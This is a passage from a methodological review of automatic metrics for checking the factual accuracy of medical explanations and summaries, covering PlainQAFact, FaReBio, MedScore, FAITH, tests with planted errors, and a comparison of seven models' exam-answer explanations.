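### Elaborations in plain-language summaries

Plain-language summaries of research resemble medical explanations more closely than discharge summaries do, because their writers add definitions and background for lay readers. In *PLAINQAFACT*, You and Guo (2025) studied 200 of them from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review authors had written each summary. Annotators with biomedical degrees compared all 2,740 sentences with the scientific abstracts and labelled each as a simplification, which restates the abstract, or an elaboration,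 which adds something. These labelled sentences form the PlainFact dataset.

Elaborations made up 44% of the sentences, and 66% of these could not be verified from the abstract. A strict faithfulness check would therefore reject about 29% of all the sentences, even though experts on the subject wrote them. One example is "Obesity is associated with many health problems and a higher risk of death", which is true and helps the reader but has no counterpart in its abstract.

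The two types can be hard to tell apart. The annotators' agreement on which type applied had a Cohen's kappa of 0.43, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one disputed case, the summary described respiratory distress syndrome as the most common cause of disease and death in babies born before 34 weeks. The abstract said almost the same about "preterm infants" but did not mention 34 weeks.

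### How PlainQAFact checks an elaboration

You and Guo's metric, PlainQAFact, looks for outside evidence only where a sentence seems to need it:

1. A classifier, trained on PlainFact, labels each sentence as a simplification or an elaboration. Its accuracy on held-out sentences was 77%.
2. For an elaboration, a search program retrieves the most relevant passages from medical textbooks and StatPearls, a collection of clinical reference articles. The program adds these passages to the abstract. For a simplification, the abstract alone serves as evidence.
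3. A language model, Llama 3.1, picks out key phrases from the sentence as expected answers.
4. A second model writes questions to which these phrases are the answers, and a filter removes questions that the summary itself cannot answer.
5. A third model answers the remaining questions by copying words from the evidence.
6. BERTScore compares each copied answer with the expected one. The final score is the average for simplifications and the average for elaborations, weighted by the number of sentences of each type.

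For the sentence "Metformin can cause lactic acidosis when the kidneys fail", the expected answer might be "lactic acidosis" and the question "What can metformin cause when the kidneys fail?" A textbook passage would probably yield the same answer, giving the sentence a high score. If the sentence named cancer instead, the expected answer would differ from the textbook's.

However, the method tests only the phrases it picks out. From "Metformin was started because kidney function had fallen", it might pick "metformin" and generate the question "What was started?" A model that has to copy an answer from the notes would probably return "metformin", so the method would miss the reversal.

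To test the metric, You and Guo had GPT-4o change every sentence of the 200 summaries, for instance by altering a number or adding a "not". They did the same with 200 summaries from CELLS, the larger collection from which PlainFact comes. In another test on CELLS, a program replaced medical terms with related but wrong ones. The table shows how well each metric separated the original summaries from the altered ones, measured as the area under the ROC curve multiplied by 100. QAFactEval is an older question-answering metric that uses no outside evidence.

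| Metric | PlainFact | CELLS | CELLS, swapped terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 99.2 | 99.3 | 98.4 |
| PlainQAFact | 96.4 | 93.8 | 90.2 |
| QAFactEval | 96.4 | 93.5 | 89.4 |
| AlignScore | 92.5 | 89.6 | 75.9 |
| SummaC | 74.1 | 67.6 | 61.7 |

PlainQAFact clearly beats AlignScore only on swapped terms, and it scores about the same as QAFactEval in every column. The classifier had also trained on most of PlainFact's sentences, so the CELLS results are the fairer test. All these scores probably overstate how well the metrics work, because every sentence in a false summary was false, and one wrong sentence in an otherwise sound explanation is much harder to find.

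Outside evidence improved PlainQAFact's score when the test contained only elaborations. The metric scored 72.7 with the abstract alone, 75.4 with only textbooks and StatPearls, and 81.0 with all three. In a similar test that used the annotators' labels instead of the classifier's, it scored 83.3, significantly better than AlignScore, while GPT-4o scored 88.7.

GPT-4o was also faster, taking about 2 seconds per summary compared with 30 for PlainQAFact. PlainQAFact still has the advantages of running on freely available models and keeping its questions and answers for a reviewer to inspect. Its scores also varied less between runs, although You and Guo ran the GPT-4o judge at a setting that makes its output more random.

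### True additions in summaries by language models

In these tests, people wrote the summaries and researchers introduced the errors. Fang, Dai and Karimi (2024), in *Understanding Faithfulness and Reasoning of Large Language Models on Plain Biomedical Summaries*, instead collected mistakes made by language models. Their dataset, FaReBio, has 1,445 sentences from 175 plain-language summaries, written by seven models that each summarized 25 biomedical articles. Two medical doctors marked each sentence as faithful or unfaithful to the article. They also flagged sentences that were unfaithful but true, which Fang and colleagues call factual hallucinations.

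About 11% of the sentences were unfaithful, and for most models the true additions outnumbered the false statements. Fewer than 5% of any model's sentences were both unfaithful and false. Summaries with more new wording tended to have more true additions (Spearman correlations of 0.37 to 0.43), so a model that explains more freely is likely to score lower on faithfulness even when it makes no medical mistakes.

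Existing metrics did poorly at finding the unfaithful sentences:

| Checker | Cohen's kappa with the doctors | Share of unfaithful sentences found | Share of all sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.35 | 38% | 9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.29 | 40% | 12% |
| AlignScore | 0.16 | 21% | 8% |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.13 | 95% | 60% |
| QAFactEval | 0.11 | 91% | 61% |

AlignScore agreed with the doctors on 86% of the sentences, but a program that called every sentence faithful would agree on 89%. It found about 33 of the roughly 160 unfaithful sentences. SummaC-Conv found nearly all of them, but it flagged more than half of the dataset, so it would save a reviewer little time. The two language models did better than the metrics, and newer ones would probably do better still.

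You and Guo also ran PlainQAFact on FaReBio, this time counting true additions as correct. It scored 66.1, below AlignScore (81.0) and SummaC (82.5). They attributed 52 of the 109 apparent errors they examined to FaReBio's labels, partly because the doctors had not checked faithful sentences for medical accuracy. You and Guo have an interest in blaming the labels, but PlainQAFact's score is also uncertain because only 33 summaries contained a false statement, and its 99% interval runs from 49 to 82. Still, FaReBio was the only one of their three main datasets with summaries by language models, so PlainQAFact's good results elsewhere may not carry over to generated explanations.

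Of the 57 errors that You and Guo attributed to their own method, PlainQAFact, the largest group (16) came from numbers that it did not extract as answers. One summary garbled a range of accuracy values, but PlainQAFact generated questions only about the word "physicians".

### Splitting answers into claims

Checking claims against outside knowledge usually begins by splitting the answer into small statements. FActScore, a widely used method from 2023, does this with a language model and reports the share of statements that a knowledge source supports. Its developers designed it for biographies, where most sentences state a fact about one person. Medical answers also contain conditional statements, advice and expressions of sympathy, which are harder to split.

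In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) give the example of a sentence that advises seeing a specialist if certain tests are rare or uncommon. FActScore's method turned it into "The tests are rare", "The tests are uncommon" and an unconditional recommendation to see a specialist. The first two claims aren't in the original sentence, and the third has lost its condition. Dropping the condition from "Stop metformin if eGFR falls below 30" would leave "Stop metformin", which is bad advice for most people who take it.

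Their own method, MedScore, gives the splitting model eight worked medical examples and tells it to keep conditions, replace vague words such as "this" and turn instructions into statements. It also shows the model the surrounding text. Huang and colleagues tested it on 300 answers by doctors from the online forum r/AskDocs, which a language model had expanded with explanations and sympathetic remarks. They then labelled by hand all the claims from three of the answers:

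| Splitting method | Claims extracted | Valid claims |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 75 | 14 (19%) |
| MedScore | 39 | 28 (72%) |
| VeriScore | 10 | 9 (90%) |

VeriScore, another general-purpose method, made few mistakes but skipped most of the content. It returned no claims for 15% of the 300 answers. Three answers are too few for precise percentages, but the table shows why an evaluator has to count missing claims as well as bad ones.

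After splitting an answer into claims, MedScore checks each claim against one of three sources: a model's own knowledge, the original doctor's answer, or the five most relevant passages from a medical library. The score is the share of claims judged true. Huang and colleagues found that it changed considerably with the splitting method, the source and the model, so "factuality" scores from different studies may not be comparable. When the source is a model's own knowledge, a reviewer also has no passage to inspect.

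*MedRAGChecker* (2026) argues that splitting answers into claims too finely is mostly harmless, because each fragment can still be verified. In one of its examples, a model extracted the same fact about metformin and glucose production twice. Such repetition can change an average score. An answer with one true and one false claim scores 1/2, but it scores 2/3 if the true claim is extracted twice. Invented claims are worse, and they accounted for 6% of the extraction errors in that study.

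Newer systems can split orderly text into separate claims well. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), medical doctors checked facts extracted from the conclusions of systematic reviews and rated 96.4% as faithful and 90.5% as non-redundant. A conversational answer to a patient is probably harder to split, so an evaluator should read a sample of the extracted claims before trusting any score that depends on them.

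### Checking claims with a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between concepts, such as "metformin – treats – type 2 diabetes". Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, use one to check answers without a reference. Their system, FAITH, draws on the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which connects 3.4 million medical concepts through more than 23 million relationships. It works in four steps:

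1. GPT-4o turns the answer into claims with a subject, a relation and an object.
2. The program matches the subject and object to concepts in the graph. UMLS groups synonyms and spelling variants, so "haemoptysis" and "hemoptysis" (coughing up blood) lead to the same concept. FAITH labels claims with unmatched terms as unverifiable and leaves them out.
3. It finds the shortest path between the two concepts.
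4. It scores each claim and averages the scores, which range from −1 to 1.

The score for a claim has the form

claim score = S / C

S is the average cosine similarity between the relation in the claim and the relations along the path. C is the path cost, which increases with every intermediate concept. General concepts such as "disease" increase it more than specific ones, because they connect almost everything. It is lower if the relations on the path often occur together with the relation in the claim.

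Twenty UK clinicians each rated five answers to medical exam questions. The answers came from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 or the official answer key. FAITH's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.70 with the ratings, the highest of any metric compared. BLEU-4, an overlap metric similar to ROUGE, reached 0.08. FAITH's scores hardly changed when GPT-4o paraphrased the answers. The error that clinicians marked as most serious in an answer was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims 84% of the time, so the scores could help a reviewer decide where to look first.

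The study covered only 16 questions, so the exact correlation is uncertain. The formula may also not distinguish opposite claims well. "Metformin treats kidney failure" and "Metformin is contraindicated in kidney failure" link the same two concepts, so the formula has to tell them apart mainly by the similarity of their relations, and embeddings of opposites can be close together. A claim with three parts also has little room for a condition such as "below an eGFR of 30", and a general graph contains nothing about what happened to a particular patient.

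### Missing, outdated and disputed evidence

A checker that finds no evidence may wrongly reject a true claim. FAITH avoids this for claims with unmatched terms by leaving them out, but then an answer with ten claims might get a good score based on the three that the graph covers. Reporting the number of unverifiable claims beside the score would make this visible. FAITH's performance also fell when Zhou and colleagues deleted a random 20% of the graph's concepts.

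A library search can return the wrong evidence instead of none. When You and Guo's system checked a correct sentence describing a contraceptive patch as a thin, adhesive square, it retrieved a passage about dressings for skin grafts, and the sentence scored badly. Huang and colleagues removed Wikipedia from their medical library because searches sometimes returned the plots of medical films and television series.

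Outdated evidence can be harder to notice because it looks authoritative. Until 2016, the US label for metformin restricted its use by creatinine level, and some patients above the limit had an eGFR that doctors now consider acceptable for the drug. A checker that relies on an older textbook could therefore mark a correct explanation as dangerous. An evaluator can reduce this risk by storing the date of every passage and preferring current guidelines.

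Web search gives access to newer material but also to unreliable pages. *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about pancreatic cancer, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro check each claim with web search and counted an error only if both models found one. This rule reduces false alarms but misses errors that only one model detects.

Experts sometimes disagree. The US label advises against starting metformin at an eGFR between 30 and 45, while the European product information allows it at a reduced dose. Whether "Metformin can be started at an eGFR of 40" is acceptable therefore depends on which document the checker retrieves. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), a study of medical fact-checking, experts weighed research abstracts by quality, date and relevance before reaching a verdict, and could record that an abstract supported a claim only under certain conditions. A checker limited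 to "true" or "false" cannot express such conditional support. For such claims, it is more useful to show the reviewer the conflicting passages with the country and date of each.

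## Testing the metrics on deliberately introduced errors

A few invented sentences about metformin can show that a metric makes a certain mistake, but not how often it would make that mistake on the explanations an evaluator has to score. The evaluator can find this out beforehand by planting errors in sound explanations and scoring both versions. Waiting for models to produce errors is slower because, as *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) points out, natural errors are infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model and expensive to label. The evaluator already knows the location and type of each planted error.

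### Building the test set

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect explanations that a clinician has confirmed as sound. They should not be the references themselves.
2. Make one small harmful change to a copy of each explanation.
3. Make a harmless change of about the same size to another copy.
4. Ask a clinician who did not write the changes to confirm that the harmful copies are wrong and the harmless ones still right.
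5. Score all three versions with every metric, using the settings, sources and references of the planned evaluation.

These invented examples cover the main types of error:

| Type | Sound text | Harmful change | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | No signs of lactic acidosis | Signs of lactic acidosis | No evidence of lactic acidosis |
| Dose | Metformin 500 mg twice daily | Metformin 5000 mg twice daily | Metformin 0.5 g twice daily |
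| Drug | Metformin was stopped | Metoprolol was stopped | Glucophage (a brand of metformin) was stopped |
| Side | A stone in the left kidney | A stone in the right kidney | A stone in the left-hand kidney |
| Time order | Metformin was stopped after eGFR fell | Metformin was stopped before eGFR fell | Metformin was stopped once eGFR fell |
| Cause | Dehydration caused the kidney injury | The kidney injury caused dehydration | Dehydration led to the kidney injury |

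Introducing errors into the reference itself makes the test too easy. ROUGE and BERTScore give a text identical to the reference a score of 1.00, so almost any change lowers the score, and the metric seems to detect nearly every error. Copies with only harmless changes reveal this problem because their scores fall too.

The clinician's check matters because even expert texts can contain mistakes. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 40 clinical notes from ACI-bench, a public collection of conversations between doctors and patients with expert-written notes. Clinicians reviewed the original notes and found that 32 of them contained statements the conversation did not support. One note recorded tenderness in the left wrist of a patient who had come about pain in the right arm. A metric that gives such a note a low score may be right, but the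 score would count as a false alarm in the test.

The planted errors also need checking, especially if a language model wrote them. A clinician who reviewed model-made errors for *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026), a study of radiology metrics, found one "corrupted" report that was identical to the original. In another, the supposed negation error only changed "In comparison with" to "Compared with". Deciding whether a changed number matters also takes clinical judgement. Li and colleagues count it as harmless to change a breathing tube's reported position from 1 cm to 0.9 cm above the point where the windpipe divides, although a strict comparison of numbers would flag the change.

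Fifty pairs are enough to detect large weaknesses in a metric. If it scores the sound version higher in 45 of them, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 79% to 96%. Reporting results separately for each type of error requires more pairs, since nine successes out of ten give an interval of about 60% to 98%.

### Correct pairs without a usable cut-off

Suppose a metric gives these scores to four sound explanations and their corrupted copies:

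| Case | Sound | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The metric scores every sound explanation higher than its own corrupted copy. In real use, an evaluator has a single explanation and no corrected copy to compare it with, so the metric must also separate sound explanations of one case from corrupted explanations of another. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures this by comparing each sound text with each corrupted one, which gives 16 pairings. The sound text for case A scores higher than all four corrupted texts, those for B and C score higher than three each, and the one for D scores higher than only its own copy. The AUC is therefore (4 + 3 + 3 + 1)/16 = 11/16, or 0.69.

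The errors lower the scores by 0.02 to 0.15, but the sound texts already differ from each other by up to 0.32. Case D might score low simply because its explanation uses plainer language than the others. No single cut-off works well:

| Accept scores of at least | Sound texts accepted | Corrupted texts rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 62.5% |
| 0.82 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 75% |
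| 0.65 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 50% |
| 0.58 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 62.5% |

Even the best cut-off, 0.82, accepts the corrupted explanation of case A and rejects the sound one of case D.

The same gap appeared in an early test on news. For *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to introduce one error into each summary of a CNN or Daily Mail article, which produced 889 pairs of original and altered summaries. The metrics compared each summary with its article. The table shows some of the results for the 693 pairs where the instructions named the type of error. Guessing would give about 50 in both columns.

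| Metric | Pairs in the right order (%) | AUC × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 91.9 | 60.1 |
| QAFactEval | 84.0 | 71.5 |
| BERTScore | 81.4 | 55.0 |
| SummaC | 68.4 | 55.9 |
| ROUGE-2 | 67.2 | 53.2 |

BARTScore was the best metric for choosing between two versions of the same summary, but it was poor at judging a summary on its own. It could therefore still help someone decide which of two edits to an explanation is safer. AlignScore did not exist at the time, so the test did not include it.

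The type of error also made a large difference, which an overall average would hide. ROUGE-2 ordered 86% of pairs correctly when the worker had inserted a person or thing that the article did not mention. When the worker had changed what happened using information from the article itself, ROUGE-2 ordered 52% correctly, no better than guessing, while BARTScore ordered 97% correctly. Hospital records often contain both "started" and "stopped", so a medical explanation that swaps them may be closer to the second kind of error.

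### Setting the cut-off on separate cases

The cut-off of 0.82 looks 75% accurate partly because it was chosen to fit those eight scores. If a metric gave random scores to four sound and four corrupted texts, its best cut-off would still average 67% balanced accuracy and would reach 75% or more in 40% of such tests. On new texts, that cut-off would be right only half the time. With 100 texts of each kind, the average for random scores falls to 54%, so larger sets reduce the problem but don't remove it.

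An evaluator should choose the cut-off on one set of cases and measure its accuracy on another. All versions of an explanation, sound or corrupted, must stay in the same set. Otherwise, the second set may contain near-copies of texts used to choose the cut-off, and it is no longer a fair test. Different models' explanations of the same patient should stay together for the same reason.

The right cut-off also depends on the kind of text. One chosen for short exam explanations may reject most plain-language letters to patients, as it would reject case D. Before applying a cut-off to a new kind of explanation, the evaluator should score a sample of correct explanations of that kind and count how many fall below it.

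### Results on medical texts

Tests on medical texts have mostly found that similarity scores change little when errors are introduced. Gupta and colleagues planted eleven types of defect, one at a time, in their 40 notes. Scores from ROUGE, BERTScore and a comparison of medical terms changed by at most 0.037. Model judges that each answered one narrow question did much better, with a median recall of 0.95 for the planted defects. When the same judges answered one broad question, they found every planted defect but also flagged 70% of the unaltered notes, a problem that testing only altered notes would have missed. Gupta and colleagues work for Suki AI, a company with an interest in automatic checks of clinical notes, and they did not publish the judges' instructions.

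A metric may be detecting errors even if its score drops only slightly. If harmless changes lowered the score by only 0.001, a drop of 0.02 would be a clear signal. The metric's range also matters, because raw BERTScores fall within a narrow band.

#### CT reports

Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026), in *CTest-Metric*, combined three tests of eight metrics for reports on chest CT scans:

- **Planted errors.** A language model inserted one, two or several errors into radiologists' reports, mostly by swapping left and right or adding and removing negations.
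- **Rewording.** The same model rephrased reports that seven other language models had written, with instructions to keep the clinical content.
- **Expert ratings.** Clinical experts rated 175 generated reports, the 25 from each model on which the eight metrics disagreed most.

Several errors together lowered BERTScore by 0.02, the smallest drop of any metric. GREEN, a language model trained to identify and count errors in radiology reports, fell by 0.08 with one error, 0.13 with two and 0.61 with several. F1-RadGraph, which compares the findings and their relations extracted from both reports, fell by 0.09, 0.16 and 0.40 respectively.

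The results were similar for the expert ratings. Scores based on words or embeddings (BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore) had Spearman correlations of 0.26 to 0.35 with the ratings, compared with 0.53 for F1-RadGraph and 0.70 for GREEN. These correlations apply only to the reports on which the metrics disagreed most and could be different for ordinary reports. The seven models were also small or old by current standards, so their mistakes may have been cruder than those of newer systems.

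Rewording changed the word and embedding scores by between −1% and −49%, depending on the metric and the model. F1-RadGraph changed even more, by between −42% and +69%, although its scores had responded well to planted errors. CRG, a score based on which abnormalities a report mentions, was among the most stable, but it correlated negatively with the expert ratings. Stability alone is a poor reason to choose a metric, because a program that gave every text the same score would pass any rewording test.

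Sharma and colleagues planted errors in the reference reports but reworded generated ones, so the two kinds of change cannot be compared directly. Nobody independently checked the edits either, so some may have been wrongly labeled as errors or as harmless. A stronger design would make both kinds of change to the same confirmed text.

#### Conclusions from negated evidence

*MedMeta* introduced the errors one step earlier, in the evidence that the models read. It gave language models the abstracts of the studies combined in each of 81 meta-analyses and asked them to write the meta-analysis's conclusion. In one condition, it first reversed the factual claims in all the abstracts. The models mostly turned the reversed claims into fluent, false conclusions.

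BERTScore compared every conclusion with the one in the published meta-analysis. For Gemini Flash 2.5, the average score was 0.855 with true evidence and 0.845 with negated evidence. For five of the other six models, the false conclusions scored slightly higher than the true ones, and for the sixth the scores did not differ. A ranking based on BERTScore would therefore not show that a model's conclusions were false.

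A panel of three language-model judges rated Gemini's conclusions 3.16 out of 5 when they were based on true evidence and 1.01 when they were based on negated evidence. A working metric should show a large drop like this. The judges' ratings correlated at 0.65 to 0.81 with those of nine people with backgrounds in pharmacy, biology or health science, but that comparison included no conclusions based on negated evidence.

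The published BERTScores are averages, so they don't show how often the true conclusion scored higher than the false one for the same meta-analysis. Negated evidence can also change more than one word in a conclusion. The experiment is closer to a real failure, in which a model relies on a bad source, than to a controlled test of single edits.

#### Plain-language summaries

APPLS, a test set by Yue Guo and colleagues, applies planned changes to plain-language summaries of biomedical research to test informativeness, simplicity, coherence and faithfulness separately. To reduce faithfulness, a program swaps numbers, verbs or medical terms, or negates sentences. None of the 14 metrics tested responded properly to all four kinds of change, so Guo and colleagues recommend using several together.

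Rules like these are easy to apply and repeat, but You and Guo caution that the altered summaries may be incoherent or implausible. A program might replace "kidney" with "liver" in one sentence and leave "kidney" in the next. A metric's score could then fall because of the clumsy writing rather than the medical error.

### Testing only harmless changes

Mujahid and colleagues ran the opposite test. GPT-4o made seven kinds of change to summaries of long documents, all meant to preserve their factual consistency:

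- paraphrasing the text;
- simplifying complex sentences;
- replacing words with synonyms;
- using a smaller vocabulary;
- condensing the summary;
- expressing a statement through a negation, as in "was not continued" for "was stopped";
- adding an unrelated but true sentence from the source.

A reliable metric should give nearly the same score before and after each change. None of the six metrics that Mujahid and colleagues tested did so consistently. AlignScore and SummaC-ZS were the least reliable. BARTScore fell after nearly every type of change to summaries of court judgments but stayed fairly steady on science fiction and computer science texts. MiniCheck's scores changed little overall, but it was less reliable on the equivalent negations, especially in the court judgments. This matters in medicine because doctors write both "afebrile" and "no fever", and a metric that is sensitive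 to the word "no" could reject either one.

An automatic entailment check was the only control on GPT-4o's changes. This check may misjudge a rewording, so a clinician's review would be safer for a medical version of the test. The test also contained no planted errors, so it cannot show whether the steadier metrics would detect a real mistake.

### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

The main objection to these tests is that they use errors chosen by researchers rather than errors made by a language model. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination tests, calls these synthetic errors and distinguishes them from natural errors, which models make in ordinary use. It warns that good results on synthetic errors do not necessarily carry over to natural ones.

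Gupta and colleagues tested model judges, rather than similarity scores, on misplaced text, such as a treatment plan in the section on the patient's history. The judges did well on planted errors, but against misplacements that clinicians had marked, they had a precision of 0.24 and a recall of 0.13. The planted test alone would therefore have given a far too favourable picture, although part of the gap arose because clinicians often meant that a sentence belonged in a neighbouring section, which is subtler than the planted errors.

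Planted errors can also be harder to detect than natural ones. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, most metrics had areas of 70 to 84 on errors that models made in news summaries, but only 50 to 70 on errors that people planted. Some planted errors were subtle. For example, one summary described a "communal" elevator shaft as "private", which is wrong only because the article mentions that several businesses use the elevator. Summaries by models may also contain several errors, which makes them easier to recognize than a summary with one changed word.

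Some evidence also suggests that training on planted errors can help detectors find real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors on planted errors in scientific peer reviews and tested them on 1,161 real reviews with 20 genuine errors. The best detector found all 20, but with so few errors, its true success rate could still be around 85%. Its false-positive rate was 22.1%, which would mean roughly 250 false alarms if each review counts once. Planted tests usually contain as many wrong texts as sound ones, so their results can understate how much work false alarms create when real errors are rare.

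The best answer to the objection that planted errors may differ from those models make is to add errors from real outputs. Clinicians can read explanations from the models under test, mark each error and correct it with the smallest possible change. The original and corrected versions then form a pair like those with planted errors. If 5% of explanations contain a serious error, clinicians would have to read about 1,000 to collect 50 such pairs.

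Giving the models difficult records can reduce this work. For example, a record might contain "Continue metformin" on the second day and "Metformin discontinued" at discharge. The mistakes that result are the model's own, although they will occur more often than in normal use. *Mycelium* calls such errors semi-natural. The evaluator should report results separately for planted, semi-natural and natural errors, and set the final cut-off using cases from ordinary use.

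Planted errors are still useful as a first filter. If a metric often scores "Signs of lactic acidosis" above "No signs of lactic acidosis" when the notes rule the condition out, clinicians need not spend time collecting natural errors to test it further.

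## Reading scores that rank the same explanations differently

Different metrics applied to the same explanations often rank different models first. The fullest published example is the study in which Chen and colleagues collected the Medbullets and JAMA explanations. The models it tested are now old, but its metrics are still in use and can also produce conflicting rankings of newer models.

### Seven models explaining the same exam answers

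Chen and colleagues had seven models explain why each correct answer was right and the other options wrong. MedAlpaca and Meerkat were medical models, and the other five were general ones. The researchers calculated eleven scores, including these five for the Medbullets questions (the best result in each column is in bold):

| Model | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | BARTScore+ | CTC Consistency | G-Eval Coherence |
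|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | **0.332** | **0.655** | −2.63 | 0.829 | 4.71 |
| GPT-4 | 0.312 | 0.653 | −3.02 | 0.825 | 4.78 |
| Llama 3 | 0.312 | 0.645 | −2.66 | 0.824 | **4.91** |
| Meerkat | 0.311 | 0.645 | −2.89 | 0.841 | 4.13 |
| Llama 2 | 0.300 | 0.636 | −2.52 | 0.829 | 4.15 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.300 | 0.630 | **−2.39** | 0.821 | 4.04 |
| MedAlpaca | 0.115 | 0.466 | −3.37 | **0.872** | 2.52 |

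BARTScore+ is the news version of BARTScore. CTC Consistency uses embeddings to estimate how closely the words of an explanation match the text the model received. G-Eval uses a language model as a judge, here GPT-4o, which rated each explanation from 1 to 5.

Of the seven models, all but GPT-4 and Llama 2 came first on at least one of the eleven scores. The top model also depended on the questions. On the JAMA cases, it changed for two of the five scores in the table, with Llama 3 highest on ROUGE-L and Meerkat highest on BERTScore.

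Some of these differences are too small to mean anything. GPT-4 leads Llama 3 on ROUGE-L by only 0.0001, and each model produced its explanations only once. An evaluator can check this by calculating the difference between the two models' scores on every question. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.08 (an invented value), the 95% margin for 308 questions is 1.96 × 0.08/√308, or about 0.009. GPT-3.5's lead of 0.020 over GPT-4 would exceed that margin, but GPT-4's lead over Llama 3 could be due to chance.

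### Where the disagreements come from

ROUGE-L and BERTScore put the seven models in the same order on Medbullets. This is weaker evidence for GPT-3.5 than agreement between either metric and a model judge would be, because ROUGE and BERTScore tend to move together. *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering* (Arias-Duart, Martin-Torres et al., 2025) compared metrics on open-ended medical tasks with up to 12 models. ROUGE, BERTScore and several similar scores correlated strongly with each other, while a model judge behaved differently from all of them.

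BARTScore+ ranks the models very differently. Its Spearman correlation with ROUGE-L across the seven models is 0, and without MedAlpaca it falls to −0.60. MedAlpaca failed so obviously that both metrics rank it last, which hides how much they disagree about the other six. Any correlation between metrics is worth recalculating without the models that plainly failed.

One question shows how PaLM 2 could rank first on BARTScore. A 67-year-old man fainted after hours of gardening in the heat, and his electrocardiogram (ECG) showed signs of an old heart attack. BARTScore++, the paraphrase version, scored PaLM 2's explanation higher (−3.17) than GPT-4's (−3.91). Chen and colleagues point out that PaLM 2's explanation mostly defined the conditions in the answer options and did not explain precisely why each was right or wrong for this patient. Definitions contain many predictable phrases, which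 probably helped the score. PaLM 2's explanation also included a history of smoking that the case does not mention. Neither model received the ECG, because the researchers had removed all images. PaLM 2's explanation still stated as fact that the ECG showed earlier damage, while GPT-4's said only that it "might".

MedAlpaca ranked first on CTC Consistency but last on the other ten scores. It ranked first because its outputs repeated parts of the input, and text copied from the input matches it. For one question about glaucoma, its whole explanation was the instruction to explain why option A was correct. The problem would not have shown up in accuracy, since MedAlpaca and GPT-3.5 both chose the right option for 43% of the five-option Medbullets questions. AlignScore might not have detected it either if MedAlpaca had copied sentences from the case, because the case fully supports its own sentences.

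The name of a score can also mislead. G-Eval has a separate consistency rating, and its instructions define a consistent explanation as one with "only statements that are entailed by the question". An exam explanation can hardly meet that standard, because it has to add textbook knowledge. Yet GPT-4's explanations averaged 4.75 out of 5 and Llama 3's averaged 4.82. GPT-4o probably rated them by a looser standard than its instructions set, so these ratings are weak evidence that the explanations were faithful to the cases.

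### Human ratings of 30 explanations per model

Chen and colleagues also recruited people with a master's or doctoral degree in medicine or healthcare through Prolific, an online platform for study participants. Three raters scored each explanation that GPT-4 and PaLM 2 gave for 30 randomly chosen Medbullets questions. Completeness was the number of the five answer options that the explanation convincingly justified or ruled out. The raters scored correctness and relevance from 1 to 5.

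| Average rating | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.35 | 2.67 |
| Correctness | 4.45 | 4.35 |
| Relevance | 4.61 | 4.53 |

The raters preferred GPT-4 to PaLM 2 on all three measures, but the preference was clear only on completeness. BARTScore+ ranked PaLM 2 first and GPT-4 sixth, so its ordering of these two models looks wrong. ROUGE-L and BERTScore ranked them in the same order as the raters did.

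The results are much less clear for single explanations. The table shows how four of the scores correlated with the correctness ratings of GPT-4's explanations. The intervals use the standard approximation for Pearson correlations with 30 cases.

| Score | Correlation with correctness | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | −0.01 | −0.37 to 0.35 |
| BERTScore | −0.06 | −0.41 to 0.31 |
| BARTScore+ | 0.17 | −0.20 to 0.50 |
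| G-Eval Coherence | 0.32 | −0.05 to 0.61 |

With 30 explanations, a correlation has to be above about 0.36 or below about −0.36 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level, and none of these four correlations is that far from zero. The study therefore found no reliable agreement between the scores and rated correctness, but it doesn't rule it out. ROUGE-L's true correlation could be zero or as high as 0.35. A study would need about 85 explanations to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3.

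Only one of the study's 33 correlations passes the threshold, the −0.37 between CTC Consistency and completeness. Explanations that stay close to the wording of the question may leave out more of the reasoning. But one or two of the 33 would be expected to pass by chance, so this result needs a second study.

The study design also made agreement hard to find. GPT-4's correctness ratings averaged 4.45 out of 5, which leaves little variation for a metric to predict. The raters never saw the expert's explanation, while ROUGE-L and BERTScore measure only similarity to it. A rating can also hide a serious mistake. In one explanation about asthma, PaLM 2 wrote that the ratio of two breathing measurements (FEV1/FVC) rises, when it typically falls. A rater corrected the error but still marked the explanation "mostly correct", 4 out of 5.

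Other data suggest some agreement. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Building Multilingual Language Model for Medicine*, had medical students rank six models' explanations of exam answers and found a Kendall correlation of 0.54 between their rankings and BERTScore.

### Studies with other sets of metrics

No published study seems to have run all five metrics on the same medical explanations. Chen and colleagues' scores did not include METEOR or AlignScore.

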